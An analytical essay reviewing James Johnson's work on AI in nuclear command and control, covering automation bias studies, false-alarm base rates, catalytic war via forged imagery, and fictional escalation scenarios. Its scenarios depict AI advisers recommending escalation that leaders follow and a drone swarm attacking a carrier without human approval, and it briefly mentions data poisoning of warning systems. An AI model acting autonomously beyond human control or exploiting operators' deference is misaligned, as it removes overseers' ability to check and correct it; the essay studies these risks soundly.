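# James Johnson on AI in nuclear command and control, and the charge of technological determinism

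## Nuclear command systems and the place of AI in them

James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies, argues that adding artificial intelligence to the systems states use to control their nuclear weapons makes a crisis more likely to turn nuclear without anyone intending it. Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, a journal article published online in April 2020 and in print in 2022, is mainly about software that gives advice. It argues that replacing human judgement, empathy and intuition with software in strategic decisions will be "fundamentally destabilizing", even if the software only supports the people deciding. Johnson's 2023 book, *AI and the Bomb*, applies Cold War ideas about deterrence and escalation to AI, as NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence* explains. Critics reply that such arguments treat technology as the cause of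 outcomes that result from politics, a fault they call technological determinism.

### From a warning to a launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, command posts, links and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. The American version is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a projected cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 through 2034. The systems include infrared satellites and ground radars that watch for missiles, hardened communications satellites, a converted Boeing 747 that can serve as the president's command post, and a converted Boeing 707 that relays orders to submarines. Johnson also includes missile defences and the routine testing of weapons,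 sensors and links. "AI in NC3" can therefore mean software in any of these parts, most of which are far removed from the decision to fire.

A land-based missile fired from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States. An infrared satellite would detect the rocket's heat within the first minute or so, and warning officers would then have roughly three minutes to say whether they believe the signal. Timings like these are estimates by former officers and outside analysts, notably Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer; the real ones are secret. US practice calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, but a ground radar cannot see a missile until it climbs above the horizon, perhaps ten minutes into the flight.

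Meanwhile, officials get the president onto a conference call, and senior officers set out the options. The president has roughly six to ten minutes to decide if the American land-based missiles are to leave before the incoming warheads can hit them. The president then confirms their identity with a code, the Pentagon sends out an encrypted order about as long as a text message, and launch crews check it against codes in their safes. Missiles in silos could launch within about five minutes of the decision, and those on submarines within about fifteen. Missiles from an enemy submarine close to the coast might land in ten to fifteen minutes, which would leave much less time to respond. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope.

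A president does not have to launch within that window, though. Submarines at sea would probably survive the attack, so the president could wait for the warheads to land and then retaliate. The deadline is this short only for a state whose policy is to keep the option of launching on warning.

### Always and never

Nuclear command has to ensure that the weapons always work when the legitimate leader orders their use and never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver popularised the name "always/never" for this standard.

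Most measures that help with one half hurt the other. A lock that keeps a bomb inert until a code arrives from the capital helps with "never", but an enemy who destroys the capital may have disabled every bomb that was waiting for the code. A government can get round this by pre-delegation, giving a subordinate (or a machine) the authority in advance to use force under set conditions, but then one frightened or mistaken commander can start a nuclear war. States have made different choices. British missile submarines can fire without a code from London, because a surprise attack might leave nobody there to send one. Johnson wrote in 2020 that China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, and he found no evidence that Beijing had delegated launch authority in case an attack killed the leadership.

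Deterrence depends on the "always" half. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons and command systems would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate with devastating effect. Strategists use the term "strategic stability" for a situation in which no nuclear power would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. That stability weakens when a leader begins to fear that waiting means losing the arsenal.

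War can also turn nuclear without anyone planning it. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as crossing a threshold. For example, an air force might bomb a radar to clear a path for its planes, and the enemy, who also relied on that radar for nuclear warning, might take the raid for the start of a first strike. Accidental escalation results from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act, as when a faulty chip makes a screen show missiles that do not exist and a leader retaliates. In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other, for example by hacking one state's warning network to fake an attack by its rival.

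### Automation before AI

Johnson notes that both superpowers automated parts of their command, targeting and warning systems during the Cold War to make retaliation after a first strike more certain.

The Soviet Union went furthest with Perimeter, a system that entered service in the mid-1980s and is often called the "Dead Hand" by Western writers. Former Soviet officers have described how it worked. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the General Staff had failed, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country radioing launch orders to the missiles below. The last step therefore still required people, although the designers had considered a version without them. According to Johnson, Russia's missile commander confirmed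 in 2011 that Perimeter was operational, but its present capabilities are unknown.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, defended the system because leaders who trust that retaliation will happen even if they die have less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. Whether or not he was right, automation in nuclear command can discourage a hasty launch as well as encourage one.

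The best-known case of automation going wrong is from the same period. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Satellites in a new Soviet warning network had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the heat of rockets. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm to his superiors, though he had no proof that it was one. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that the ground radars showed nothing.

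Petrov read a machine's warning sceptically. He had no authority to launch anything, several people stood between him and a launch order, and nobody can know that a different report from him would have ended in war. The usual account, in which he saved the world by refusing to obey a machine, is therefore a little too simple. Judging such warnings is part of the warning stage, one of the areas where governments are most open about wanting AI.

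### AI in nuclear command in 2026

Public knowledge is thin, and it gets thinner the closer one comes to the decision to launch.

There is at least a stated interest in using AI for warning and intelligence analysis. In Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, the US Congress listed stronger early-warning networks among the opportunities that AI offers, along with more efficient planning and better modelling of the weapons in the stockpile. In 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then head of the command that warns North America of missile attack, described military trials in which software searched satellite images and other data for small changes at foreign bases, to give leaders days of notice instead of minutes. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, writes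 that AI is already in use in stockpile work and in "some components" of NC3, but open sources give little more detail than that.

Decision support means software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or recommends actions, while a human formally decides. The public record on its use consists mostly of intentions. General Anthony Cotton, while head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs American nuclear forces, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop. That could describe a program that tidies up a briefing or one that ranks strike options for a president with six minutes left, and the risks of the two are very different. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI spread across the whole system may give leaders false confidence in the information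 in front of them. Johnson told the NTI seminar that AI tools would influence every stage of a decision whether or not a person is in the loop. One concern is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output in place of one's own checking. Johnson also said at the seminar that AI could improve safety and reduce human error.

No nuclear state has said that it has given AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons or that it intends to. Johnson wrote in 2020 that nuclear-armed states generally agreed that they should not delegate such decisions to machines, partly because machine-learning systems are unpredictable and hard to explain. Perimeter is the closest known system to this, but it is described as using sensors and fixed rules, not machine learning.

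### What states have promised

The most quoted promise dates from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that the two affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used almost the same words in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). The promise takes the form of these two press statements, with no treaty and no means of checking compliance. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so each government remains free to use AI in everything that leads up to that decision. It also did not require either government to change course. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the agreement did not arise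 from fear that either country was about to hand control to AI.

American policy goes further on paper. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond launch to warning and advice, though being in the loop may only mean that somebody reads the output. France and Britain use similar wording for their own sovereign decisions. In Section 1638, Congress set a narrower US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a presidential order requires "positive human actions". A president could act on a machine's bad advice without breaching that principle.

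On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded human control and oversight over all nuclear command systems, including any that contain AI, and urged nuclear states to publish doctrines ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Such resolutions are not binding. The Assembly's record gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia had opposed the text in committee in November, as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In the final vote, every nuclear weapons state abstained or voted against it, according to Mennesson and Harjani (2026) in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*.

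China, France and Britain therefore withheld their support from a resolution that cites their own promises with approval. Its scope may be part of the reason, since human control over the launch decision is a much smaller concession than oversight of every sensor and link, plus a published doctrine. The often-quoted American objection about a "global governance regime" for AI belongs to a separate resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 to 5. The United Nations lists the five votes against as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

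Promises about AI in military decisions generally are vaguer. At Lima the two presidents also called for a "prudent and responsible" approach to military AI, in a sentence separate from the nuclear one. Neither country joined the declaration at a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both but includes nothing about AI in nuclear command.

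Donald Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This is one official's spoken account, reported by Reuters and carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's written version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military or nuclear uses, and it presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement. A nuclear launch is presumably a major military action, but the 2024 Lima sentence remains more precise about nuclear weapons. Udinmwen's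 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) also points out that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work.

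## How advice from AI could become delegation

Governments have promised to keep humans in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Johnson's 2020 article is about how much software may already have settled by the time a human gets to decide. Johnson does not number the steps, but the argument comes to six claims:

1. Governments will not knowingly give machines the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but they will use AI more and more to support the people who make strategic decisions.
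2. Support at the tactical level does not stay there. Software that sorts intelligence or flags a threat shapes what commanders believe is happening, and so it shapes their strategic choices.
3. People who share a task with a reliable machine check less, and may follow it even against contrary evidence. Its advice then works as a decision, although a human is formally in charge.
4. Almost no data exist on nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train a warning system on simulations.
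5. Software is bad at interpreting the actions by which rivals show that they are ready to fight or would like to stop.
6. Machine speed, together with hacking and false data, leaves people too little time to notice a mistake and correct it.

The argument that advice could become delegation depends mostly on officers deferring to the AI. If they kept checking all of its output, poor training data and misread signals would only produce bad advice that they would reject.

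The body of the article is more cautious than its abstract, which describes AI advice as fundamentally destabilising. In the body, Johnson writes that such tools are "not necessarily destabilizing" but could become so if planners treat them as a cure for human error. He also lists benefits. AI could defend command networks against hacking, jamming and physical attack. Better communications could give commanders more time in a crisis, and better sensors and testing could prevent accidents. Automating repetitive work would prevent some mistakes by tired or biased people, and drones could relay messages where satellites cannot. Johnson never systematically weighs these benefits against the risks, so the article does not establish the abstract's stronger claim.

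It is easier now than in 2020 to judge whether tactical support stays tactical. During the US war against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps to identify targets. It gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes such software as a key part of how American forces hit thousands of targets in a short time. People still made the decisions, but the software made it much easier to choose a campaign of that size and speed, which was a strategic decision. This supports Johnson's claim, though only for a conventional war.

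### Deference to machines

According to the psychological research that Johnson draws on, people are slow to trust an algorithm, but their trust grows as it proves reliable and can then survive evidence that it is wrong. They also tend to treat a machine that shares their task as a team-mate, and people in teams often make less effort than people working alone, which psychologists call social loafing. A human in the loop may therefore be less attentive. Johnson's military example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot air-defence crews fired on friendly aircraft. US Army investigators found that automation bias had played a part.

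People can also reject a machine's advice when it is correct. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

Most earlier experiments on automation bias dealt with aviation or used small American samples. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile, using three features such as the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds the person then got advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was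 right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People who had failed every practice round switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The estimate for people with the most background in AI is based on a small group, since only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, because some of the advice was right and some agreed with what the person had already said.

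The West Point study measures bias more directly. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and civilians did so 9.0% of the time. When only rounds in which the AI was wrong are counted, the adjusted estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

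Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The rejection figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. An AI gave the advice in about 45% of rounds, so 702 people with five easy rounds each would have had roughly 1,580 easy rounds with AI advice, and the paper counts 1,592. If the count does include rounds with agreement, someone who started with the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected good advice.

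"Black Box Warfare" (abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support*, 2026) offers stronger evidence of distrust. In two experiments, researchers tested a replica of a real AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The personnel were averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, but less so when the system explained its output. If distrust grows with the stakes, officers might be more suspicious of a nuclear warning than of anything else on their screens.

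None of these experiments put people in a nuclear warning centre. *AI-nuclear integration* summarises the nearest one, an undergraduate thesis that placed participants in a situation like Petrov's and reports evidence of automation bias. The aircraft task also leaves out errors of omission, such as missing an attack because the system gives no alert. A twelve-minute survey cannot reproduce the trust that an operator might develop over years at a console.

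Training seems to help. Johnson notes in a footnote that people who learned about automation bias beforehand made fewer errors of certain kinds, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends training along with better design and procedures. The cadets' results fit this, although Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Johnson's fear that operators will follow recommendations "blindly" goes further than the evidence, which supports the milder claim that some people defer some of the time, and more often if they are badly trained. In nuclear warning, even a small rate of deference could be dangerous.

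### An alarm that is usually false

Nobody has ever fired nuclear missiles at another country, so developers have no real examples of such an attack on which to train a warning system. They do have data on launches, because warning satellites regularly detect missile tests and rockets carrying satellites into orbit. But they would have to invent the details of an attack, including how many missiles are fired, from where, and what events precede it. Johnson considers it extremely risky to rely on simulations for this.

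The rarity of attacks causes trouble even with an excellent sensor. The following numbers are an invented illustration. Suppose that the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million, that the system detects 99.9% of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm in one quiet hour out of 10,000. The probability that an alarm means an attack is then

(0.999 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0099

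or about 1%. A million hours would bring roughly one real attack and a hundred false alarms. An officer who hears "99.9% accurate" and concludes that the missiles are almost certainly real has it nearly backwards. The system would also run for about 14 months between false alarms, which is plenty of time to come to trust it.

Adding a second sensor helps far more than improving the first. If the second has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, alarms from both raise the probability from 1% to about 99%. This is why the American practice of using two independent sources matters. Two AI systems trained on the same simulations might make the same mistake at the same time, in which case the second alarm would add very little.

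How far an alarm can be trusted also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand, which changes with politics and which no sensor can measure. In a crisis so bad that an attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance each hour, a single alarm from the original sensor would be right about 91% of the time. Petrov used his own judgement to assess how likely an attack was. The Soviet Union also tried using software, a program called VRYAN that was meant to warn its leaders of an American first strike. According to Johnson, its input data were often biased, and the results deepened the Kremlin's fears.

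Countries must also choose which error to risk when they set up the software. Johnson writes that Chinese planners worry more about missing a real attack and American planners worry more about false alarms, so the two countries might set the same software quite differently.

### Signals, speed and tampering

In a crisis, a state may put its bombers on alert to show that it would fight, while holding back other forces to show that it would rather not. Johnson argues that software pursuing a fixed goal, without empathy, would misinterpret such mixed messages, especially attempts to calm things down. It would also have to interpret the rival's software. His evidence is thin, consisting mainly of a 2020 RAND report on deterrence and reasoning from what machines lack. He describes a human failure in a footnote, where American planners in the Vietnam War used game theory to plan their bombing and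 underestimated how unpredictable people are in war. A fair test would compare software with people like these planners, but Johnson doesn't make that comparison.

The claim about speed is right about only some parts of a crisis. Software cannot make a missile fly faster, so the few minutes a president might have to decide depend on geography and launch policy. Good warning software could even give the president more time, as Johnson allows in his list of benefits. Machine speed matters more in the conventional fighting that might come first, when each side's systems react to the other's faster than commanders can follow.

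An attacker could tamper with a system by corrupting the data from which it learns (data poisoning), without the operator or the software detecting it. Operators can see what goes into a machine-learning system and what comes out, but they would struggle to work out why it produced a particular warning, especially in the three minutes or so they have. Johnson also expects rivals to rush systems into service before testing them properly, which would leave more of these weaknesses in place.

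### Automation as a threat

A state might also automate on purpose, to frighten a rival. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The strategist Herman Kahn wrote about a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver sees that only one of them can still swerve, and so has to swerve. A commitment to automatic retaliation is supposed to work the same way.

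Automating a nuclear launch can help deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. Johnson compares a state that automates but cannot show it to a driver in a game of chicken who has torn out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window. The driver has lost the ability to swerve and gained nothing. Proving that a launch is automated would be hard, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not the software that would launch the missiles, and a leader could keep a secret way to switch it off. The article's subtitle, "Dr. Strangelove Redux?", refers to Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film, in which the Soviet Union has built an automatic doomsday machine but has not yet announced it when American bombers set out.

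In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. They surveyed British Members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public about a future Russian invasion of Estonia. Each person read one randomly chosen Russian warning to NATO countries against taking certain military action to help Estonia. Some warnings were vague, while others explicitly threatened nuclear use, either by ordinary means or through an automated system.

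Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones, and they made people more willing to give in. All three samples gave at least some evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective than threats that humans would carry out, although Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". But compared with a vague threat, an automated one also left the public more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Members of the public, but not the MPs, also thought accidental nuclear use was more likely with automation than without it.

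These respondents were told about the automation in the scenario, so the study does not resolve Johnson's doubt about how a state would prove that it exists. The study does more to weaken his assumption that governments will not knowingly hand over launch authority, because it identifies a motive for doing so. Automation can also be useful without other states knowing about it. Yarynich argued that Perimeter would reassure the Soviet leaders themselves.

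Johnson expects automation to be more likely in authoritarian states and in states that doubt their weapons would survive a first strike. A dictator who fears a coup may want as few officers as possible involved in a launch. A state that fears for its arsenal wants to be sure that it can retaliate. Horowitz (2026) similarly writes that states with more confidence in their second strike seem less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways, though he adds that it is early to judge.

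The argument about dictators is weaker. Johnson's main examples are China and North Korea, but he describes both as possibly insecure about their arsenals too, so we can't tell from them which of the two reasons matters. He also found no clear evidence in 2020 that China was using AI in its nuclear command or planned to. A dictator might equally distrust a machine that could act without him. The United States is a democracy with a fairly secure second strike, yet some scholars have called for an American Dead Hand, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out.

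### Whether AI can do a commander's thinking

Johnson's main examples in the 2020 article reflect the AI of the time. They are two programs by the company DeepMind: AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaStar, which beat a leading player of the video game StarCraft II in 2019. He doubted that such successes would carry over to nuclear command, and cited a forecast that AI might play parts of military wargames at a superhuman level by 2040.

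Those programs each mastered one game by playing it an enormous number of times. The language models that armed forces are now trying out learn from huge amounts of text, and can discuss a crisis that nobody prepared them for. Developers can therefore build an adviser despite the shortage of data on nuclear attacks, but the shortage still prevents them from finding out how good the adviser is.

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that AI could not make command decisions or help much with them. They say war demands abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence. Petrov reasoned this way when he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Machine learning relies on induction, or generalising from past examples. Hunter and Bowen hold that induction cannot substitute for abduction, so more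 data or computing power will not solve the problem.

They aim this argument at "military AI optimists", but Johnson does not fit that group well. Their endnotes cite his 2020 article twice, once right after a page about KAIROS, an American military research programme that links separate events into a pattern and suggests responses. Johnson had used KAIROS to show how AI might work in nuclear command, but he also described the technical obstacles. He expects commanders to rely on AI and thinks they would often be wrong to do so.

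Johnson made a similar argument a year before Hunter and Bowen in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022). The paper starts from the American military theorist John Boyd's description of decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting is the step in which people use experience and culture to make sense of what they see. Johnson argues that AI cannot reliably help commanders understand a strategic situation, let alone replace them, because war takes more than readily available data and "inductive machine logic". He still expects armed forces to adopt AI, and thinks that limiting it to tactical tasks will do little to contain the strategic effects. If Hunter and Bowen are right that AI cannot handle new situations, Johnson's worry is more serious, because such a system is most dangerous to an officer who defers to its advice.

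Their premise still has defenders. *On the Stochastic Nature and Abductive Appearance of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that current language models generate output from learned associations, even though it can look like abduction. That argument concerns how the models produce explanations and does not settle how good the explanations are. Language models in 2026 routinely suggest a cause for a fault in a computer program, test it, and try another if it fails. Whether this counts as true abduction matters little to someone who relies on the result.

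Military Strategy Magazine reports that language models were unreliable at calculation, geography and long-term memory in trials at the US Army War College. These faults of particular models do not show a limit in principle, because later models and added software can reduce them. Hunter and Bowen's claim that more computing power would not help looks much weaker than it did in 2023.

A narrower version of the objection still holds. When a model repairs a program, its explanation can be checked within seconds, but an officer learns whether a missile warning was right when the warheads land or fail to. Armed forces can therefore see these systems improve at almost everything except the judgement that matters most here, and that improvement may itself make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always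 highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

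## How a conventional crisis could turn nuclear by mistake

The 2020 article is about AI that advises the people in charge of nuclear weapons. Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* (2023) extends the argument to AI with no formal link to nuclear weapons, such as software in drones, conventional missiles and cyberattacks. After chapters on strategic stability and deterrence, the book describes three ways a crisis could turn nuclear without anyone planning it: inadvertent escalation, an "AI-security dilemma" and catalytic war. According to *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of the book in Arms Control Today, Johnson uses "AI" as shorthand for a group of technologies that includes space technology, GPS and 3D printing. This broadens the book's scope but makes it harder to tell how much of the danger comes from AI.

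### Attacks that hit nuclear forces by mistake

In a 1991 book, the political scientist Barry Posen named three main causes of inadvertent escalation. One is the security dilemma: when a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours become less safe, and they often cannot tell whether its new weapons are for defence or attack. The others are the confusion of war (the "fog of war") and military doctrines that favour attacking. Johnson's *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021) adapts Posen's model to AI.

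Escalation starts with a conventional attack that also threatens nuclear forces. Johnson's main example is a war between the United States and China. American forces tend to target an enemy's command systems, and China mixes its nuclear and conventional missile forces. An attack meant to disable the conventional missiles might therefore cut off the nuclear ones too, and Chinese leaders could feel pressure to use their nuclear weapons before they lost them.

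Johnson thinks AI makes accidental nuclear escalation more likely because it could help an attacker find weapons that survive by hiding, such as mobile missile launchers and submarines. The software might not even have to work, since escalation depends on whether the other side believes it does. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often relying on outdated or inaccurate figures. He also draws on prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so a government that fears for its survival may take bigger risks.

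AI could also add to the fog of war by giving leaders more, but less trustworthy, information. Johnson's example is the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, when false stories and doctored images spread on social media after a terrorist attack in Kashmir and fed calls for retaliation. The case shows that false information can inflame a crisis between nuclear powers, though people could have made fakes like these without AI.

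Governments could stop this chain at several points. Before a war, they could keep nuclear forces and their command systems separate from conventional ones, and rivals could agree not to attack each other's nuclear command. During a war, commanders can avoid attacking certain targets, and a leader who is confident that the arsenal will survive does not have to act at once. Johnson suggests that AI might also help, since better warning software could let Beijing tell whether an incoming attack was conventional or nuclear.

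### Defences that look like threats

The AI-security dilemma works more slowly and begins in peacetime. One state adopts AI to protect itself. Its rival takes this as preparation for an attack and adopts AI in response, so the first state feels its fears were justified. The satellite-image software General VanHerck described could give leaders earlier warning, but it could also help them find targets.

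Arms Control Today gives three reasons why Johnson considers this worse than the older security dilemma. Breakthroughs in AI could come so fast that states fear being second. Civilian products, such as navigation satellites, produce data with military uses, so a rival may feel threatened by something its owner regards as peaceful. And companies develop much of the technology for commercial reasons that governments do not control. Civilian products may also ease a rival's fears, because the rival can often buy a commercial product and find out what it does.

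Johnson also describes a related problem, the "capability/vulnerability paradox". Armed forces that depend on digital networks fight better, but their dependence gives an enemy a reason to strike first and disable the networks. The side that depends on the networks also has a reason to strike first, while they still work.

This mechanism makes each side more likely to believe the worst in a crisis but does not itself fire a weapon, so governments may have years to deal with it. According to the review, Johnson suggests a ban on AI enhancements to nuclear deterrent forces as a possible first step, along with talks that include AI companies. Compliance with a ban would be hard to check because software does not show up in satellite images.

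### A false leak about missile launchers

In a catalytic war, the third party needs no nuclear weapons of its own. It could be a small state or a group of hackers with a convincing fake. Johnson gives the example in the 2020 article of a false leak about mobile missile launchers, and in 2021 he similarly imagined a third party spreading false reports of missiles leaving their garrison. The following version, with India and Pakistan, is an illustration of how such a leak might work:

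1. India and Pakistan are already in a crisis. A third party forges satellite pictures of Pakistani launchers leaving their base and leaks them online.
2. Automated accounts spread the pictures. Indian intelligence software, which collects material from the internet, flags them as a sign of attack.
3. Indian leaders, under pressure from a frightened public, put their own missiles on alert.
4. Pakistan has done nothing so far, but it notices the Indian alert and sends its launchers out of their base so that they would survive an attack.
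5. India now has genuine pictures of Pakistani launchers on the move.

By the last step it hardly matters that the leak was false, because the real evidence agrees with it.

Forgery is much older than AI, and Johnson acknowledges the same of disinformation in general. AI makes good forgeries cheaper and lets more people produce them. Forgeries can also enter a government's assessments through software that gathers open-source intelligence.

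The best time to stop the escalation is before the Indian alert, when India could check the base with its own satellites or call Islamabad. Once Pakistan has moved its launchers, checking only makes the situation look worse. Even then, leaked pictures cannot produce the infrared and radar signals of a missile attack, so a state that waits for both would not launch because of the pictures. The forger can cause an alert, but a war would require a further mistake.

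### A war in less than two hours

*AI and the Bomb* opens with a fictional "flash war" between the United States and China in June 2025. It lasts less than two hours and kills millions of people, and afterwards nobody can explain exactly what happened. Johnson's *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022) tells such a story minute by minute. Both governments have rushed AI advisers into service without fully testing them.

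- **06:30:** A Taiwanese coastguard boat collides with a Chinese uncrewed vessel and sinks it. Bots and deepfakes inflame the situation within 20 minutes.
- **07:15:** Cyberattacks on American and Taiwanese military systems increase, and China's mobile nuclear launchers make suspicious movements.
- **07:20:** The American software recommends a show of force. Five minutes later the White House approves a flight over the Taiwan Strait by an autonomous bomber.
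- **07:40:** The Chinese software raises its estimate of the threat of an American attack. It then advises a limited conventional strike on American forces in the Pacific, including those on Guam.
- **07:50:** Chinese leaders, afraid that the United States is about to disarm them, approve the strike.
- **07:55:** The American software warns Washington and recommends a limited nuclear strike. A nuclear exchange follows.

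Leaders authorise the bomber, the Chinese strike and the nuclear exchange, and neither side uses fully autonomous weapons. So the story depends heavily on how often leaders do what the software advises. Suppose, for illustration, that the war happens only if they follow its advice three times in a row. If they follow it nine times out of ten, the war happens about 73% of the time, compared with once in a thousand if they follow it one time in ten. We cannot tell from the experiments on automation bias which rate is closer to that of a president considering nuclear war.

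Johnson's *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (2024) moves the flash war to 2030 and adds a second story. The paradox comes from the strategist Glenn Snyder. If two countries can destroy each other, neither wants an all-out war, but both may feel freer to start a small one because they trust that fear of all-out war will keep it small. Scholars disagree about whether that trust is justified. In the "red-line" model, small wars carry a negligible risk of all-out nuclear war. In the "brinkmanship" model, they always carry some risk of escalating out of control, and states exploit that risk to win concessions. Johnson favours the brinkmanship model.

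In the second story, China invades Taiwan. A swarm of Chinese drones that has lost contact with its controllers autonomously attacks and cripples an American aircraft carrier. The United States sends a bomber to make a limited conventional strike on a naval base on Hainan that also houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. Beijing takes this as an attempt to destroy its nuclear deterrent. It attacks American forces and bases in Japan and Guam, and sets off a nuclear device at high altitude off Hawaii to disable electronics.

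This scenario closely resembles Posen's account of inadvertent escalation. AI matters most at the beginning, when the drones attack without human approval. People make the more dangerous decision to bomb a base that houses nuclear submarines, and they could have made it with the aircraft of the 1990s.

Johnson mentions in footnotes how each story might have gone differently. In the flash war, commanders might have gained time to think. In the invasion, a person could have made the final decision on the drones' attack, although Johnson expects the tactical advantages of autonomy to outweigh ethical objections.

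### What the stories can show

Johnson writes that the scenarios are meant to "illustrate and critically evaluate, rather than predict". A scenario can show that each step on a path to nuclear war could follow from the one before without anyone acting absurdly, and it can show planners where they might break the chain. It cannot show how likely the path is, because the author chooses every step. Even if one path is unlikely, the overall risk may not be low, since there may be many other paths.

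The Taiwan stories contain small, careless errors, even when judged only as tests of coherence. In both versions of the flash war, leaders authorise the nuclear exchange on 12 December, but the crisis takes place on 14 June. The 2022 version gives Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, a third term, though Taiwan's constitution allows only two in a row. These errors do not affect the escalation, but political feasibility is one of Johnson's own tests of a good scenario.

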